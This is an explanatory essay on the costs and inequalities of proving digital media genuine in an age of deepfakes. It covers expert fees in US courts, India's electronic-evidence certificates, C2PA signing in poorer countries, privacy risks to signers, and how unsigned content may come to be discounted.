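A criminal defendant who cannot afford an expert can sometimes get public money for one. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give such a defendant access to a psychiatrist when sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. Many lower courts have extended the principle to other experts, provided the defendant shows a specific need. Later in 1985, in *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, the Supreme Court found no violation in refusing experts to a defendant who had offered little more than "undeveloped assertions" that they would help.

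The standard for getting money for an expert can be circular when the evidence is a suspected deepfake. The defendant first has to explain what looks wrong with the video, which may itself require an expert.

In federal criminal cases, the Criminal Justice Act covers necessary expert services. The base limit is $2,400 for each provider and rises with federal pay. At an assumed rate of $350 an hour, $2,400 buys just under seven hours of an expert's time. A judge can approve more for unusual work, and defence lawyers may spend a base amount of $800 without asking the court first.

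Limits like these can harm defendants even after they are repealed, if lawyers believe they still apply. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), a lawyer in a death penalty case thought the state would pay no more than $1,000 for a firearms expert, but state law no longer contained that cap. He hired an expert he considered inadequate because he could find nobody else at that price. The Supreme Court ruled that the lawyer's failure to ask for more money was constitutionally deficient. Anthony Hinton left prison in 2015, after almost 30 years on death row.

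*Ake* doesn't cover ordinary civil cases. A poor plaintiff in federal court can ask the court to waive the filing fee, but the waiver doesn't cover an expert's fee. Winners usually can't recover the expert's fee either. Unless a statute or contract provides otherwise, the loser in federal court owes only the standard attendance fee for the winner's expert, which is $40 a day plus travel costs.

### A tenant against a landlord

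A tenant wants $3,000 back from a landlord because water came through the bedroom ceiling for months. The tenant has an unsigned phone video of the leak. The landlord's evidence is signed footage from a corridor camera, which shows a plumber arriving. The landlord says the repair was finished that day. State courts hear most such disputes and have their own rules, so the example applies the different approaches described above.

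All the prices and hours here are assumed. An examiner charges $350 an hour and needs 16 hours to defend the tenant's video, for a total of $5,600: eight hours to examine the phone, four to write a report and four in court. Supporting a challenge takes an examiner eight hours, or $2,800. The landlord's lawyer charges $300 an hour. A certificate for the corridor footage costs the landlord $100 in every version.

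If the tenant must prove the video genuine with an expert, as the New York dissenters fear, the tenant must pay $5,600 and the landlord need not spend anything on a challenge. The other three rows show what happens if the landlord has to challenge the video under the draft Rule 901(c).

| What happens | Landlord's cost to challenge | Tenant's cost to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant must bring an expert from the start | $0 | $5,600 |
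| Landlord only says the video is fake (one lawyer hour) | $300 | $0 |
| Landlord hires an examiner to support the challenge (plus one lawyer hour) | $3,100 | $5,600 |
| Landlord points to missing metadata and the lack of an original file (two lawyer hours) | $600 | $5,600 |

If the tenant has an 80% chance of winning with the video and a 30% chance without it, the video raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. That makes it worth half of the $3,000 at stake, or $1,500, which buys about four hours of the examiner's time. The tenant is better off abandoning the video than paying $5,600 to defend it. If the judge accepts the challenge in the last row, the landlord gets rid of the video for $600.

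The tenant might also suspect that the landlord's corridor footage is fake. The draft rule would treat both sides equally, but that footage has a signature, metadata and a record of who handled it. The tenant could not point to missing paperwork and would probably need the $2,800 examiner just to start the inquiry. On these figures, challenging the unsigned video costs a fifth as much as challenging the signed one.

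The tenant has some cheaper options. Keeping the phone and the original file would answer part of the landlord's objection. A neighbour's photo of the same ceiling, or a text message sent to the landlord that night, could corroborate the video without an examiner. This evidence would help the tenant far more than a detector's score, but a tenant who has traded in the phone or lives alone may not have it.

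### Delfino's argument about access to justice

Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, argues in *Pay-to-Play* (2025) that the costs of litigating AI-generated evidence, particularly expert fees, create barriers to justice. Delfino proposes changing the rules on expert fees and re-examining who pays for these disputes. An opinion article, Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, adds that AI-generated evidence could worsen existing disparities.

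The argument is strongest if people can't resolve a deepfake dispute without an expert. In *Amyda* they could, because the victim recognised so much in the video. But such testimony saves the cost of an expert only if courts can rely on it. The paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) questions whether they can, since the rules assume that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't.

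Judges don't always have the means to investigate suspect evidence themselves. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the court found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes and dismissed their case. It also suspected other exhibits but said it lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

Federal judges could already put Delfino's idea into practice through Rule 706, which lets them appoint a neutral expert and, in most civil cases, divide the fee between the parties in whatever proportion they choose. A judge could make the landlord pay all of it. But judges seldom appoint such experts, and a neutral expert's mistake may go unnoticed if neither side can afford another expert.

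Another option would be to make the challenger pay. That would protect the tenant's video, but it would also stop a poor defendant from challenging a rich opponent's fake. Dividing the fee according to wealth avoids this problem, but the court would have to examine both sides' finances, and the split would achieve little in a family case where neither parent has any money.

A more basic objection is that shifting a cost doesn't reduce it. In the tenant's case, the examiner costs $5,600 and the claim is worth $3,000, so hiring one is wasteful no matter who pays. Fee-shifting makes sense when the stakes are high, as in a serious injury claim or a child custody dispute. In a small claim, the tenant would gain more from a rule that neither an unsupported accusation nor missing metadata alone triggers an inquiry.

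Delfino also helped limit the costs of the draft deepfake rule by recommending, in a report to the committee, that it cover only generative AI. Delfino argued that a rule about AI in general could lead to pointless disputes over security footage that someone had merely sharpened. The committee adopted the narrower wording but planned to ask outside experts about the issue again.

### Does a missing credential count against a file?

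There is no known ruling on whether a court may treat a missing Content Credential as a sign of fabrication. In *Amyda*, the court accepted a video that had no established digital history. That suggests a missing credential would not prevent a court from accepting a recording under the present rules, at least where a witness can identify what it shows.

Capra's proposed list could change this. It mentions missing metadata, not C2PA, but a lawyer could easily argue that a missing credential belongs in the same category. Brinsa predicts that courts will rely increasingly on the record of how a file was created, which usually belongs to a company or institution. At the October meeting, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson told the committee that a scientific method for detecting AI images was unlikely to exist in the future. If Anderson is right, hiring a better examiner won't solve the problem,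 and a file's history will become even more important.

Metadata can expose a fake. In *Mendones*, one file's metadata listed an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required features that only much newer models had. Missing metadata is much weaker evidence of fakery than such a contradiction, because messaging apps routinely remove metadata from genuine files.

A missing credential can be weak evidence that a video is fake. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a video is fake, and that 95% of fakes and 90% of genuine videos have no credential. Learning that the credential is missing raises the chance of a fake to only 10.5%. If signing became so common that only 20% of genuine videos lacked a credential, learning this would raise the chance to about 35%.

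But the second figure would be wrong for a tenant whose phone can't sign videos. No genuine video from that phone would have a credential, so a missing credential gives the judge no reason to become more suspicious. A fair court would ask whether the phone could have attached one, and the tenant would need to know enough to raise the point.

### India's certificate for electronic records

In India, a party offering a copy of an electronic record in court must pay for paperwork before anyone has disputed that the record is genuine. Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the 2023 evidence act that took effect on 1 July 2024, requires the party to file a certificate with the copy each time. The person in charge of the device signs one part of the certificate, and an expert signs the other. The certificate identifies the device and gives the file's hash.

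Section 65B of the old evidence act did not require the expert's signature. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar* (2020), India's Supreme Court held that the section made a certificate compulsory for copies, but that an owner could instead bring the original device to court and testify about it. A party who couldn't get a certificate from whoever controlled the device could ask the court to order one. If judges read the new act the same way, a tenant in Delhi could avoid the expert by handing over the phone, but might have to go without it for a long time.

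The Indian system makes costs more predictable and spreads them over many more people. If an expert charges 2,000 rupees for a certificate and opponents dispute one recording in 20, the parties spend 40,000 rupees on certificates for every disputed recording. In an American court, the other 19 would cost nothing to authenticate, but the disputed one might need a full examination.

The certificate also doesn't replace that examination. Its hash can help show that a file hasn't changed during years in a police store, but it can't show whether an AI generator made the file the week before it was hashed.

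### Charities and international criminal cases

International criminal courts are more flexible. Judges at the International Criminal Court weigh a recording's relevance and value as evidence against any unfairness it would cause, and no single certificate is decisive. But somebody still has to show where a video came from, often years after a war and in another country, and charities do much of this work.

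The UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Berkeley Protocol in 2020 to set professional standards for investigators who collect evidence online. An investigator who finds a video should record its web address and when they found it, preserve the page around it, compute a hash and log everyone who handles the copy. The protocol isn't binding. It is free to read, but following it takes labour. Assuming 20 minutes of this work per video, 1,000 videos would take one person 333 hours, or about eight weeks, before anyone analyses what they show.

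The eyeWitness to Atrocities app starts earlier, recording the time, location and nearby wireless signals at the moment of filming and computing a hash of the file. The International Bar Association launched the free Android app in 2015 with the legal information company LexisNexis. The user sends the encrypted file to a secure server, where lawyers from the charity that runs the app review it and keep a record of its custody that they can give to a court.

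In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia leaders of crimes against humanity in a trial that used images from a phone app designed to authenticate them. The people who took the pictures didn't have to buy a special camera or hire an examiner, but they needed a suitable phone, had to install the app in advance, and risked being caught with it.

This arrangement moves the expense from witnesses to charities without requiring any court to change its rules. It helps prosecutors more than defendants, because charities that document atrocities mostly supply investigators and prosecutors, while a defendant who disputes a video has to rely on legal aid to test it. The charity's obligation may also last for decades, because a suspect can stay free that long before a trial. Throughout that time, the charity has to keep its records and find donors to pay for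 them, so that someone can explain in court how the server worked in the year of the atrocity.

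## Barriers and risks in poorer countries

Suppose the march took place in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. The bystander takes the same picture, and the police call it AI-generated. Price is now a bigger barrier, because a phone or certificate that costs the same in dollars takes far more of a Tanzanian income. A trusted signature also depends on certificate sellers, technical support and official papers that prove who a publisher is, and some of these may be missing locally. Signing also creates a record, which helps strangers trust the picture but may help the police find whoever took it.

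A charity can remove the price barrier for a bystander by buying them a phone that supports content authentication, but the phone may make them easier to trace. A local newspaper would still have no one to call when its signatures fail.

### What the prices mean locally

National income per person in 2023 was about $1,200 in Tanzania, $5,000 in Ukraine and $80,000 in the United States, according to the World Bank. The table converts three prices into days of that income. The certificate prices are assumed values within the range that publishers pay.

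| Item | Price | Tanzania | Ukraine | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper identity certificate, per year (assumed) | $300 | 91 days | 22 days | 1 day |
| Google Pixel 10 | $799 | 243 days | 58 days | 4 days |
| Dearer identity certificate, per year (assumed) | $2,000 | 608 days | 146 days | 9 days |

These averages overstate the problem for newsrooms, which can share one certificate among all their staff. A hypothetical outlet in Dar es Salaam with a budget of $60,000 a year would spend 5.8% of it on a $500 certificate and $3,000 of certified software. An American local outlet with revenue of $900,000 would spend 0.4% on the same purchases. The Tanzanian outlet can hire engineers at local wages, so labour, which makes up most of the bill in a rich country, is less of a worry. But it has to buy the certificate, and probably the software, from abroad at prices set in dollars.

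*Content authenticity and provenance Resource guide* (Garza Ochoa, 2025), written for the media development organisation RNW Media, warns that many independent outlets will be unable to adopt authentication without cheap tools that they can expand as they grow. It recommends open-source software but says that newsrooms need dedicated resources to maintain and update whatever they install, so even free software costs them money.

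A bystander has no employer to help pay for a phone. When Google launched the Pixel 10 in August 2025, it did not officially sell the phone in Tanzania or Ukraine, so buyers there had to use an importer and pay its markup. According to the research firm Canalys, about half of the smartphones shipped in Africa in 2024 came from Transsion, the Chinese maker of Tecno, Infinix and itel phones. Google was not among the five largest suppliers. Many Transsion phones cost less than $150, and phones this cheap are the most likely to lack the security hardware needed for the higher assurance level. Signing will therefore reach most African phone owners only if the makers of cheap phones build it in.

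### A free app in Venezuela

A free signing app on a phone someone already owns avoids most of this expense. The Carter Center, an American non-profit that observes elections, tested one during its 2024 mission in Venezuela. Ingo Boltz, who supported the mission, describes the results in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*.

The Center ruled out cameras that sign their images because they cost too much. Instead, it installed two apps on its observers' work phones and trained the observers to use them. One was a commercial app built around C2PA, and the other was a free, open-source app from the human rights sector.

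The observers still often used the phone's ordinary camera, especially when they were in a hurry, because a signing app could take so long to start that they missed the moment. Boltz adds that some apps needed an internet connection, which was not always available, and that others limited the length of a video.

Microsoft's and Adobe's checking sites warned that credentials from the free app were of "unknown" origin, because the app's certificate was not on their lists. An observer who followed the training correctly could end up with a picture that looked more suspicious than an unsigned one. The trial took place before C2PA opened its conformance program, so a free app that has since passed should no longer trigger this warning.

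The Carter Center also wanted its pictures signed in its own name, but none of the apps it evaluated let an organisation sign with its own certificate at the moment of capture. The signature showed which app was used to take a picture, but not that one of the Center's observers had taken it.

The Center could have added its own signature afterwards, but decided not to explore this further. Boltz reasons that people who trust the Center don't need the signature, and people who distrust it will also distrust anything it signs. This overlooks that a signature could help people spot fakes with the Center's logo, and a disputed election is a likely time for those to appear.

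Even a valid signature could be lost before a picture reached its audience. Electoral Integrity Project reports that sending a picture through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, or saving it to an iPhone's camera roll, permanently removed its credentials. Email attachments and cloud storage usually preserved them. A mission can train its staff to send files by email, but it can't control how the public shares them. In a 2023 survey for Internews, a media development charity, 72% of Ukrainians said they got news from Telegram.

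### What two newsrooms said they lacked

On 23 June 2025, BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, brought two of its partner outlets into a session on C2PA at the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* (2025).

Khalifa Said Rashid edits The Chanzo, a Tanzanian digital outlet that investigates matters of public interest. He said fake posts with its logo and colours had repeatedly forced it to issue public denials. Tanzanian outlets had published protest videos without dates, and during a new protest people would share the old footage as if it had just been filmed.

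Kyrylo Iesin of Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, said recommendation services such as Google Discover lacked the signals needed to show readers valuable journalism. Suspilne was competing for attention with Russian disinformation, and Iesin wanted to give audiences another way to recognise trustworthy reporting.

Both outlets hoped C2PA would help, but they needed platforms to use its information. Charlie Halford, the BBC engineer on the panel, said that social media companies had mostly used C2PA to identify AI-generated content and had done less to show which publisher a post came from. Even if The Chanzo signed everything it published, it could still have to deny the next fake, because readers would see no difference between the fake and a real post. A signature with a reliable date could stop someone from passing off today's footage as new in 2028 if viewers could see it, but it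 would not help with the undated videos already in circulation.

Halford's list of requirements for wider adoption included signing built into ordinary devices, tools for removing dangerous details, and ways for newsrooms to protect their private keys. He also said publishers would have to explain the labels to their audiences.

Neither partner named price as an obstacle. That is weak evidence that price doesn't matter, since the session lasted half an hour, Rashid took part through a short recording, and the host was a charity that helps both outlets. But a larger grant would not have fixed the problem Rashid described, because The Chanzo doesn't control how platforms display its work.

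### Who can vouch for a newsroom

If The Chanzo wanted an identity certificate, it would probably have to buy one from a foreign company. Of the four certificate authorities that IPTC endorses for publishers, DigiCert, SSL.com and Trufo are American, and GlobalSign belongs to a Japanese group. Vetting is a bigger obstacle than distance, which matters less for a digital file than for a camera repair.

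The authority can easily check the registration of a company listed in a reliable public register. It may have difficulty checking an outlet in exile, an outlet that the government has closed, or three volunteers who report local news on Facebook. A government that refuses to register an outlet could therefore keep it from getting a trusted signature, even if officials don't know about C2PA.

The organisations that shape and supply the system are also concentrated in richer countries. None of C2PA's eleven steering members has its headquarters in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and the main makers of signing cameras are Japanese or German. The customers SSL.com names in *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* include Ukraine's Suspilne, Taiwan's Numbers, South Korea's MarkAny and France's Imatag. These show some reach beyond the United States, but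 only Suspilne is from a poorer country. SSL.com chose these examples, and they don't cover every certified company.

Even in a rich country like the Netherlands, many media organisations lack the time, knowledge or resources to adopt C2PA, according to SIDN's *Technology as trustmark*. But Media Campus NL and a software company, Dawn Technology, are developing an open-source tool that other Dutch outlets can reuse instead of building their own. It will link signatures to verifiable electronic identities, and the broadcaster VPRO is testing it. An outlet in Dar es Salaam may have no similar project to rely on.

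### How Ukraine's public broadcaster began signing

In July 2026, about a year after the forum, Suspilne launched a test version of Content Credentials on its website. Readers can open a "cr" mark on a photo to see where it came from. The system covers only photos so far, and Suspilne plans to add audio and video.

Suspilne had a lot of help. BBC Media Action paid for two professional cameras that support C2PA and for subscriptions to services that transfer and process the photos securely. SSL.com gave it the signing and identity certificates. Tim Murphy, a mentor with the Content Authenticity Initiative, provided engineering support. Suspilne also had its own software developers, and the project passed C2PA's conformance program.

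The British government was behind the charity's money. CEETV's *BBC* (2026) reports that the Foreign Office supported the partnership, and that BBC Media Action had worked with Suspilne for more than a decade, including on keeping it on air during the war. Few newsrooms of any size have such a long relationship with an organisation whose parent helped found C2PA. The Chanzo also had BBC Media Action as a partner but was still learning how to apply the technology in June 2025, when the BBC was already planning a pilot with Suspilne.

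The project is a case of a poorer country adopting content authentication not long after richer ones. France Télévisions was the first broadcaster to use C2PA systematically every day, according to *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* (Rat, August 2025). Suspilne's test version came eleven months later, while many Dutch outlets were still waiting for a usable tool. IPTC reports that at an October 2026 meeting in Tokyo, Suspilne explained to other media organisations why it signs its journalism.

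Suspilne's success also has limits. It runs several television channels, radio stations and a national network of local channels, so two cameras can take only a small share of its pictures. It can add its own signature to other photos at publication, but readers have to rely on its checks instead of evidence from the camera. Suspilne also built its wartime audience partly through Telegram. If the app treats Suspilne's photos as it treated the election observers' pictures, people who see them there get no credentials.

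Suspilne clearly has more basic needs than provenance, though neither it nor The Chanzo told the forum that provenance could wait. Iesin mentioned that Russia had launched more than 370 drones and missiles at Ukraine the night before the session. Ukrainian law entitles the broadcaster to 0.2% of the previous year's state spending, but the Council of Europe's *Independent and Ethical Media Must Remain Key to Preserving Democracy* reports that it has received less. Donated certificates don't pay reporters' salaries, and a newsroom given the choice might well hire another reporter instead. The grant was still worthwhile if the donors would not otherwise have paid for salaries.

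BBC Media Action wants to support 1,000 media outlets in fragile environments. Giving them certificates would be fairly easy, but it would be much harder to find 1,000 outside engineers or to fund developers at outlets that have none.

### When a signature helps the police

A subsidised camera can put its owner in more danger. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, uses fictional scenarios (seven, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*) to show how content records could expose the people who make or check them. WITNESS supports provenance, which the report's presenter, Jacobo Castellanos, called "a key tool for reclaiming trust".

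Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* includes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs her production software. By default, the program adds her account details to everything she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in a menu she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

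In another scenario, a human rights group hides its name when it signs footage from a war zone, but uses the same tool to sign work from safer places under its own name. A government compares the tool's signature in the anonymous footage with the group's public archive. Few people in the region use that tool, and the government already knows the group has staff there, so it can work out who was filming.

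This second danger is greater where signing is rare. If 300 people filmed the march and the signature on a leaked clip reveals only that a Pixel made it, the police would have 30 suspects where one person in ten uses a Pixel, but only two where one in 150 does. The bystander in Dar es Salaam, where Pixels are presumably scarce, would therefore be less anonymous than a bystander in Chicago with the same phone. Cheap phones that signed by default would make signing safer as well as more affordable, because each signed clip could have come from more people.

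Techdirt also quotes WITNESS as saying that a government could pass a law requiring journalists to register with a national authority before their content could carry verified credentials, without any change to the C2PA standard. Server logs are a less obvious risk. When a device requests a time-stamp or a checking tool contacts an outside server, the server may record who made the request, when and roughly where. A reader who checks a leaked photo could therefore leave a trace, much as the person who signed it could.

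These cases are invented, so they can't show how often such things happen. But C2PA itself acknowledges the risk. In an assessment of possible harms quoted by World Privacy Forum, it wrote that C2PA-enabled tools "may result in human rights violations" and that state actors could misuse the system. C2PA also tells product makers to let people choose whether to include personal information, but the Forum found that an actual product could override this guidance, as the filmmaker's software does in the scenario.

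### Removing details and hiding the signer

The simplest defence is to redact dangerous details from the manifest. The World Privacy Forum says this works for some kinds of information but not all. C2PA warns in its own assessment that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. Redaction also comes too late if the police seize the phone with the original file on it, or if a server has already logged the signing.

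An anonymous certificate goes further by hiding the signer from the start. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains why this is difficult under the present standard. Signers of C2PA manifests use a conventional type of certificate, which the issuing authority can always recognise later. If a photographer uses the same certificate for two pictures, viewers can also tell that both have the same signer.

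The Pixel 10's separate certificate for each photo stops viewers from making that connection, but Paquin notes that the issuer can still recognise and trace each certificate. Google says it doesn't link certificates to user accounts, but a Pixel owner has to trust Google to keep them separate, including when a government asks for information.

A photographer can also create a certificate under a pseudonym, without involving any authority. This would suit an artist who wants people to recognise a body of anonymous work, but it would be of little help to a bystander nobody has heard of.

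Two newer methods would hide the signer from both viewers and the issuer. In one, which uses BBS signatures, an issuer signs a credential containing several facts about a person, such as their name and employer. For each picture, the person generates a new proof that reveals only selected facts. A photographer could show that a news agency had accredited them without revealing who they were, even to the agency.

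The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. After the phone signs the picture, software replaces the identifying parts of the certificate with a mathematical proof that the picture hasn't changed, that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate was valid when the software processed the file. Phones and certificate authorities could work as they do now, because this step happens after signing.

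The table follows Paquin's comparison and adds publisher signing.

| Method | Can viewers link two pictures to one source? | Who could still identify the source? | Works under the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Yes | Anyone who links the pseudonym to a person | Yes, but not as a trusted signature |
| New certificate for each picture | Not through the certificate | Possibly the issuer | Yes |
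| BBS signature | No | Nobody, from the signature alone | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Nobody, from the proof alone | Partly; current checking tools can't read the result |
| Publisher signs for the source | Not if the publisher removes the original record | The publisher, if it knows the source | Yes |

Paquin has built working prototypes of the BBS and zero-knowledge methods. They show that strong privacy and a verifiable signature can coexist, but the bystander can't use either method until checking tools support it. Even then, the software would have to remove other identifying clues from the manifest, such as an unusual camera model.

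### People without a publisher

For now, the bystander is best protected when a newspaper removes the phone's record from the picture and signs it in the newspaper's own name, so that the public file contains nothing about the phone.

The editor may still know who sent the picture. A court could order the newspaper to reveal the name, or the police could search its office. Paquin considers a news agency that doesn't want to be able to identify its photographer, so that nobody can force it to. Ordinary publisher signing can't guarantee this anonymity, although a newspaper that accepts anonymous submissions and keeps no logs would come close.

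This protection also depends on having a publisher who is willing and able to act. A staff photographer has one, as does an experienced activist with an editor's number, but a bystander may not. Local newspapers may belong to the government's allies or fear losing their licences, and an independent outlet such as The Chanzo might believe the picture but have no trusted certificate to sign it with. Giving every newsroom in the country a free certificate would fix only this last problem.

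A foreign newspaper would be safer from the local police, but its editors don't know the bystander and may not read Swahili. They would probably ask for the original file, the location and a way to call back. The bystander would have to send all of this to strangers before learning whether they would publish the picture.

Working through a local intermediary can help, but it puts the intermediary at some risk. Techdirt describes a WITNESS scenario in which a local outlet works with a foreign partner to hide the outlet's role in an investigation, but the content's provenance record reveals it. The foreign partner would have to remove the outlet's record as carefully as one from a bystander's phone.

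If no editor replies, the bystander can post the picture with a signature, if the phone can make one, and risk being traced. If the bystander posts it unsigned, the police can keep calling it a fake.

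## Does provenance deepen epistemic inequality?

As signing spreads, a stranger who sees the bystander's unsigned picture may doubt it because it has no signature. A few years ago almost no picture had one, so nobody could hold the lack of one against the person who took it. If strangers were already slow to believe the people who can't sign, a system meant to help honest people prove things could leave some of them worse off than before.

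### What epistemic inequality means

Epistemic inequality is unequal power to know things, to prove them and to be believed. It overlaps with three better-known ideas but differs from each.

The digital divide is the gap between people who have devices, internet connections and digital skills and people who don't. It contributes to epistemic inequality, but closing it would not end that inequality. The bystander in Dar es Salaam has a phone, a connection and the skill to post a picture, but still can't get a stranger to believe it.

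Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. One of Fricker's main examples is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose truthful testimony an all-white jury rejects. Testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer. But even if an editor has no prejudice and treats all unsigned files alike, some people will be able to prove what they saw and others won't. Fricker also discusses people who lose out because nobody thinks to ask them, which resembles an editor on deadline never opening an unsigned file.

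Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, uses the phrase "epistemic inequality" for the gap between what technology companies know about people and what those people can know. She worries that companies learn too much about someone like the bystander, while the concern here is that strangers are too reluctant to believe the bystander. Provenance could make both problems worse if people have to hand over more data to be believed.

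### The argument in five steps

The case that provenance widens the gap draws on concerns that WITNESS and C2PA itself have raised. It runs as follows:

1. Some people can get a trusted signature much more easily than others.
2. Audiences, platforms and institutions will discount unsigned content.
3. For people who could not have signed, that discount is larger than the evidence warrants.
4. Audiences and institutions already believe those people less.
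5. Therefore, provenance widens the gap in who is believed.

Step 1 is easy to support, since price, device, country and employer all affect who can sign. In its harms modelling, which assesses what could go wrong, C2PA adds that signing tools probably won't run in pirated software. It also concedes that version 2.0 of the standard may have raised the barriers for individuals and small organisations that want to sign their own work.

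Access is improving, because some phones now sign content by default and people can buy them second-hand. But better phones won't get everything signed. In a March 2025 essay on the divide between content with and without verifiable provenance, WITNESS points to the mass of recordings that predate the technology. It also warns that people who criticise the powerful may have to choose between visibility and safety if platforms demand details that could endanger them. Some professionals already make that choice. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that photographers sent into hostile places deliberately carry cameras without C2PA, so "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified".

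### Will people discount unsigned content?

Some of the organisations promoting Content Credentials want step 2 to happen. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be "signal enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy", and C2PA already advises treating such content "cautiously" in its deployment guidance.

C2PA's harms modelling, like its explainer, gives nearly the opposite advice. It says that some creators will have legitimate reasons not to use C2PA tools, and that their work "should not be dismissed or undermined" for lacking credentials. A busy newsroom is probably more likely to read the deployment guidance, which is ten pages long and explains how to check a file.

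We can't tell from this advice how audiences will react. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Under the picture, each preview had either no label, the Content Credentials logo alone, the logo with the picture's source, date and location, or a full panel that also covered verification and edits. On a seven-point scale, trust in the outlet was 0.13 points higher with the logo than with no label, 0.29 higher with the source details and 0.50 higher with the full panel. In the United States, the logo alone made no difference.

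These figures measure only the gain for labelled pictures. Because readers choose between sources, a gain for one outlet can put another at a disadvantage even if trust in the other doesn't fall. Participants' trust in the less trusted outlets, such as The Sun, was about one point lower than in the more trusted ones, such as the BBC. On the paper's estimates, full labels on both would narrow this gap by about 0.16 points, because labels helped the less trusted outlets slightly more. Full labels on only the more trusted outlets would widen it by about half a point.

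The participants also seem to have responded to how the label looked. They could not check its details, some of which the researchers had written themselves where the real ones were missing. This matters because a forger can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture, as Young and colleagues point out. Trattner and colleagues add that their layout made the label prominent, which probably amplified its effect.

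An earlier experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), tested C2PA labels in a social media setting. Trattner and colleagues report that the labels helped people detect manipulative content but reduced their trust in credible sources.

Labels on AI-generated images make unlabelled images more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by about 0.02. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same kind of spillover in two experiments with 11,044 people.

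The spillover may go the other way when labels mark genuine items. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people rated the untagged headlines as more accurate. The team's mathematical model shows that even a perfectly rational reader could react this way, because a headline without a warning may have passed a check. In a second study, about which headlines people would consider sharing, the team also marked some true headlines as verified. This slightly reversed the untagged headlines' advantage.

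That slight reversal is the closest experimental evidence for step 2, though it concerns headlines, not videos. OpenAI uses Content Credentials to identify generated images, which should make unsigned pictures slightly more believable, but Google's phones use them to identify photographs, which should make unsigned pictures slightly less believable. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

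Many people may also ignore credentials, since most sites don't display them and people often judge recordings in other ways. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied the most-liked comments on a tweet containing a fake recording of Sudan's army chief. About 82% expressed distrust. The most common reason was suspicion of the person who posted it, and only about a tenth of the reasons concerned AI. Popular comments on one social network are a poor guide to public opinion in Sudan, but people who judge a recording by its politics probably won't change their minds because it lacks credentials.

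Step 2 is more convincing for institutions. Editors and content moderators follow written procedures, so a rule to treat unsigned files cautiously could affect thousands of pictures even if no reader noticed a label. C2PA's harms modelling warns that the mere existence of provenance systems "could result in higher expectations of forensic proof" for evidence of human rights violations.

### How much a missing signature should count

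Discounting unsigned recordings is fair if they are more likely to be fake. To see how large the discount should be, let p be the share of recordings that are genuine, a the share of genuine recordings that are signed, and f the share of fakes that are signed. Forgers can get some fakes signed, for example by photographing a screen, so f is not zero.

Unsigned genuine recordings make up p(1 − a) of the total, and unsigned fakes make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that an unsigned recording is genuine is the first amount divided by the sum of the two:

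P(genuine | unsigned) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Assume that 90% of recordings are genuine and that forgers get 10% of fakes signed. Also assume that people with new phones sign 80% of their genuine recordings and people with old phones sign 5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 recordings attributed to each group.

| | New phones | Old phones |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings signed (assumed) | 80% | 5% |
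| Unsigned genuine recordings | 180 | 855 |
| Unsigned fakes | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine | 67% | 90% |
| Estimate by an observer who pools the groups | 73% | 73% |

The observer in the last row sees nine recordings from people with new phones for every one from people with old phones, and can't tell them apart. This observer's 73% is correct for unsigned recordings as a whole, but about 7 points too high for people with new phones and 17 points too low for people with old ones. No prejudice is involved, so Fricker's term doesn't apply, but honest people with old phones still lose credibility because of what other people own.

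Under the formula, a missing signature is evidence of fakery only if a is greater than f, meaning that genuine recordings are signed more often than fakes. In the old-phone group, fakes are signed more often, so a missing signature should count very slightly in a recording's favour.

People with old phones can lose more credibility even if they do nothing differently. If people with new phones start signing 95% of their genuine recordings instead of 80%, the pooled estimate that an unsigned recording is genuine falls from 73% to 58%. Each new phone that signs by default helps its owner and makes everyone else's unsigned recordings seem slightly less credible.

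*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the evidence on synthetic images and video, says missing credentials "leave origin unresolved". That is too lenient when someone's phone adds credentials by default, because their absence then needs an explanation.

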